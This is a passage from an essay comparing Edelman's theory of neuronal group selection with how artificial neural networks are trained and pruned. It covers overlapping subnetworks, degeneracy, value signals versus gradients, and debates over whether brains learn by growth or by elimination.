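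Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, made this kind of competition part of training. They gave each of 768 hidden neurons a "mass" that multiplies its contribution and rises or falls with a fitness score based on local learning signals. The full network classified about 98 percent of MNIST digits correctly. Accuracy was about 95.5 percent after they removed 35 percent of the neurons and about 88.5 percent after they removed half. Because Shah and Khan added the competition, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary SGD selects neurons. The drop of almost ten points suggests that even with added competition, training had not concentrated the task in half of the neurons.

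### Separate groups and overlapping subnetworks

Some of Edelman's evidence for neuronal groups comes from maps of the body surface in monkeys' brains. When researchers cut a nerve or repeatedly stimulated the same patch of skin, the borders within the map moved but remained only one or two cells wide, even though the incoming fibres branch over much greater distances. Edelman argues that selection acting on single neurons would have left a scattered, "salt and pepper" pattern.

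At any one time, the groups in these maps do not overlap. A brain could therefore strengthen the synapses within one group without changing neighbouring groups. SGD cannot change one subnetwork without changing others, because each weight belongs to half of all possible masks.

Whole neurons are a closer match for Edelman's groups, at least in that they are separate units. Whitley (2019), in *Neural Darwinism as Combinatorial Optimization*, compares the theory with a method that turns learning into a choice of which neurons to use, and scores each choice as a sum of terms that each depend on only a few neurons. Whitley considers Edelman's reliance on groups a weakness, because group selection is rare and unstable in evolution. But it is unstable largely because selfish individuals can outbreed the rest of their group, and neurons don't breed. A bigger problem for the comparison is that, as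 Malach and colleagues proved, choosing whole neurons in random networks with one hidden layer is much less powerful than choosing individual weights.

*A Theory of Adjoint Functors* quotes Edelman's 1987 description of selection "among huge numbers of variants of neural circuits". The number of subnetworks is far larger because subnetworks can overlap. A billion neurons divided into separate groups of 1,000 would make a million groups. The number of masks for even the small Lenet has about 80,000 digits, though many of those masks produce the same function.

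### Different structures that do the same job

Edelman used the term degeneracy for the ability of different structures to perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* distinguishes it from redundancy, in which the spare parts are copies, such as a second engine on a boat. Having both sails and oars is an example of degeneracy. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes simulations by Eve Marder in which two small circuits with quite different synapses fired in the same rhythm. Recordings from living animals confirmed that their circuits also produce the same rhythm despite differences in structure.

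Artificial networks are degenerate too. Musat and colleagues' three-layer transformer could form an induction head from any of three circuits. Evci and colleagues' separately trained and pruned ResNet-50 networks were about equally accurate but often classified the same image differently, so they did the same job in somewhat different ways.

Degeneracy makes selection easier, because a repertoire is more likely to contain something useful if many variants would work. It also makes the lottery a worse comparison. If a large share of the tickets would win, a network needs little luck to contain one, and a particular subnetwork's success is weak evidence that its initial weights were special.

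### Value signals and gradients

In Edelman's theory, broad signals of value guide the brain's selection of neuronal groups. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) traces these signals to chemicals that spread widely through the cortex from deeper parts of the brain and strengthen or weaken the groups.

Edelman tested the idea in Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. One of its values amounted to "seeing is better than not seeing". When the centre of the retina received strong stimulation, the program strengthened the synapses that had recently been active. Without instructions for moving its eye, the creature learned to follow objects and, with other values, to reach for them. When Edelman's group removed the value networks, no consistent behaviour emerged.

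In simplified form, a value signal and a gradient change a connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ as follows:

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,V\,e_{ij}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta w_{ij}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

The value $V$ is one number shared by many synapses, and $e_{ij}$ measures how active synapse $ij$ has recently been. The gradient, by contrast, has a separate component for each weight.

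Suppose the toy network must return $3x$ for positive $x$, using neuron A and a new neuron D with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.4. At $x=1$, A contributes 0.99 and D contributes −0.20, so the output is 0.79. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient step raises A's incoming weight from 0.9 to 1.14 and lowers D's from 0.5 to 0.41, so D subtracts less from the output. A value signal that rewarded this response would raise both incoming weights, because both connections were active. It could separate the helpful connection from the harmful one only over many trials in which their activity varied.

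Edelman stresses that amplification in Darwin III depends on the creature's internal values and not on "any measure of error supplied by an external observer". Ordinary training with labelled examples uses such a measure, so by this standard it is a form of instruction, even when it strengthens something that was there at initialization. Edge-popup is also a form of instruction by this standard, because it adjusts each weight's score using its own error gradient, although it never changes the weights themselves.

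Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to Edelman's theory because the reward applies to a whole answer or action. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, cites a proof that one such learning model follows the replicator equation when its steps become very small. But in a neural network, the usual methods convert the reward into a gradient for each weight. Gan and Isola's random search instead gives each altered model a single score and keeps the best, although the competitors are complete models, not parts of one network.

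### Whether new variants keep appearing

Edelman holds that the brain generates diversity throughout life, though his 1987 book was more reserved. *The neural basis of cognitive development* (Quartz and Sejnowski, 1997) quotes passages from it in which he expected degeneracy to fall as an animal learns, while new variation "remains statistically possible".

*Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* defines a unit of selection more strictly, as something that replicates and passes on its variations. It classes the models from Edelman's group as hill-climbing, which improves a solution step by step. SGD is also a hill-climbing method. Neither neuronal groups nor subnetworks copy themselves, so neither would evolve by natural selection under this definition.

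At least two papers explicitly compare gradient descent with selection in living things. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the random initial weights as a large pool of variation. In this account, gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the others, in a single round because nothing refills the pool. The paper argues that this causes catastrophic forgetting, because a network can learn a second task only by reworking the patterns it needs for the first. Erden's longer paper discusses Edelman's theory alongside this account and adds that brains can generate new variation where they need it.

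This is a conceptual argument, and some of the experiments fit it poorly. Gadhikar and colleagues' sparse networks learned the signs they needed instead of starting with them, so training did more than reduce a pool. Wortsman and colleagues' system handled many tasks with one set of random weights, so a fixed pool can evidently be enough for them all if learning one task doesn't overwrite what another needs. Erden and Faltings also point out that each new gradient affects the entire network, which seems to explain forgetting better than a shortage of variation does.

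### Growth as well as choice

Quartz and Sejnowski object that experience builds neural structures as well as selecting among them. They use "selectionism" for any theory in which the brain grows too many connections and then eliminates some. Children do have surplus connections. Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry* gives estimates of up to 1,000 trillion in a child's brain, many more than survive to maturity. But the timing fits poorly with the idea that children learn by losing connections. In the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, synapse density peaked at about two months and did not start to fall until puberty, after the most formative years of cognitive development.

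Quartz and Sejnowski also collect evidence that growth depends on activity:

- Rats that learned difficult movements had 25 percent more synapses on certain cells of the cerebellum. Rats that only exercised showed no significant increase.
- In young cats, the typical number of branch points on fibres carrying signals from the eyes rose from 34.5 to 96 in the week when the fibres began to separate by eye.
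- When researchers deprived one eye of vision, some of its fibres failed to grow in the first place. On the selectionist account, they should have grown and then shrunk.

The closest finding in artificial networks is that IMP needs rewinding to weights from early in training to find matching subnetworks in larger networks. Frankle and Carbin's project summary places these subnetworks at initialization in small networks and "early in training in larger networks". The parallel is imperfect because a dense network has all its connections from the start. Early training changes only their strengths, which Edelman's theory allows. The primary repertoire is also partly a product of neural activity, so weights from step 500 may be a better counterpart to it than random weights. If so, the need for rewinding is compatible with selection that starts later in training, but it still counts against selection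 from a repertoire fixed at initialization.

Selectionists replied that the evidence also fits their view. Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (1997) argued that it is compatible with several overlapping stages of overproduction and selection. In a commentary printed with Quartz and Sejnowski's article, Olaf Sporns called Quartz and Sejnowski's two-stage version of selectionism a caricature, because variation and amplification continue together throughout life. There is a similar overlap in Bebchuk and Shavit's networks, where new codes form in some places after competing codes have disappeared elsewhere.

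Quartz and Sejnowski answered that adding more stages doesn't settle whether activity guides growth. If activity didn't guide growth, the rats would have had to produce many more synapses than the extra 25 percent they kept. Quartz and Sejnowski accept that a growing fibre finds its target partly by chance and that the brain then eliminates some connections. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) likewise concludes that the brain needs both growth and elimination.

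George Reeke, who had worked with Edelman on the Darwin simulations, raised a more basic problem in another commentary. A synapse can prove useful only after it starts carrying signals. Growth that targeted the useful connections from the start would therefore require an effect to come before its cause. Reeke concluded that growth must be undirected, or only broadly directed, with pruning afterwards.

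This problem doesn't arise in artificial networks. Edge-popup can calculate what a removed connection would contribute and restore it for that reason. Similarly, the gradient of an ordinary weight predicts how a small change would affect the loss before SGD makes the change. Reeke's argument may give a good reason to expect trial and elimination in a brain, but it gives none for a network trained by SGD.
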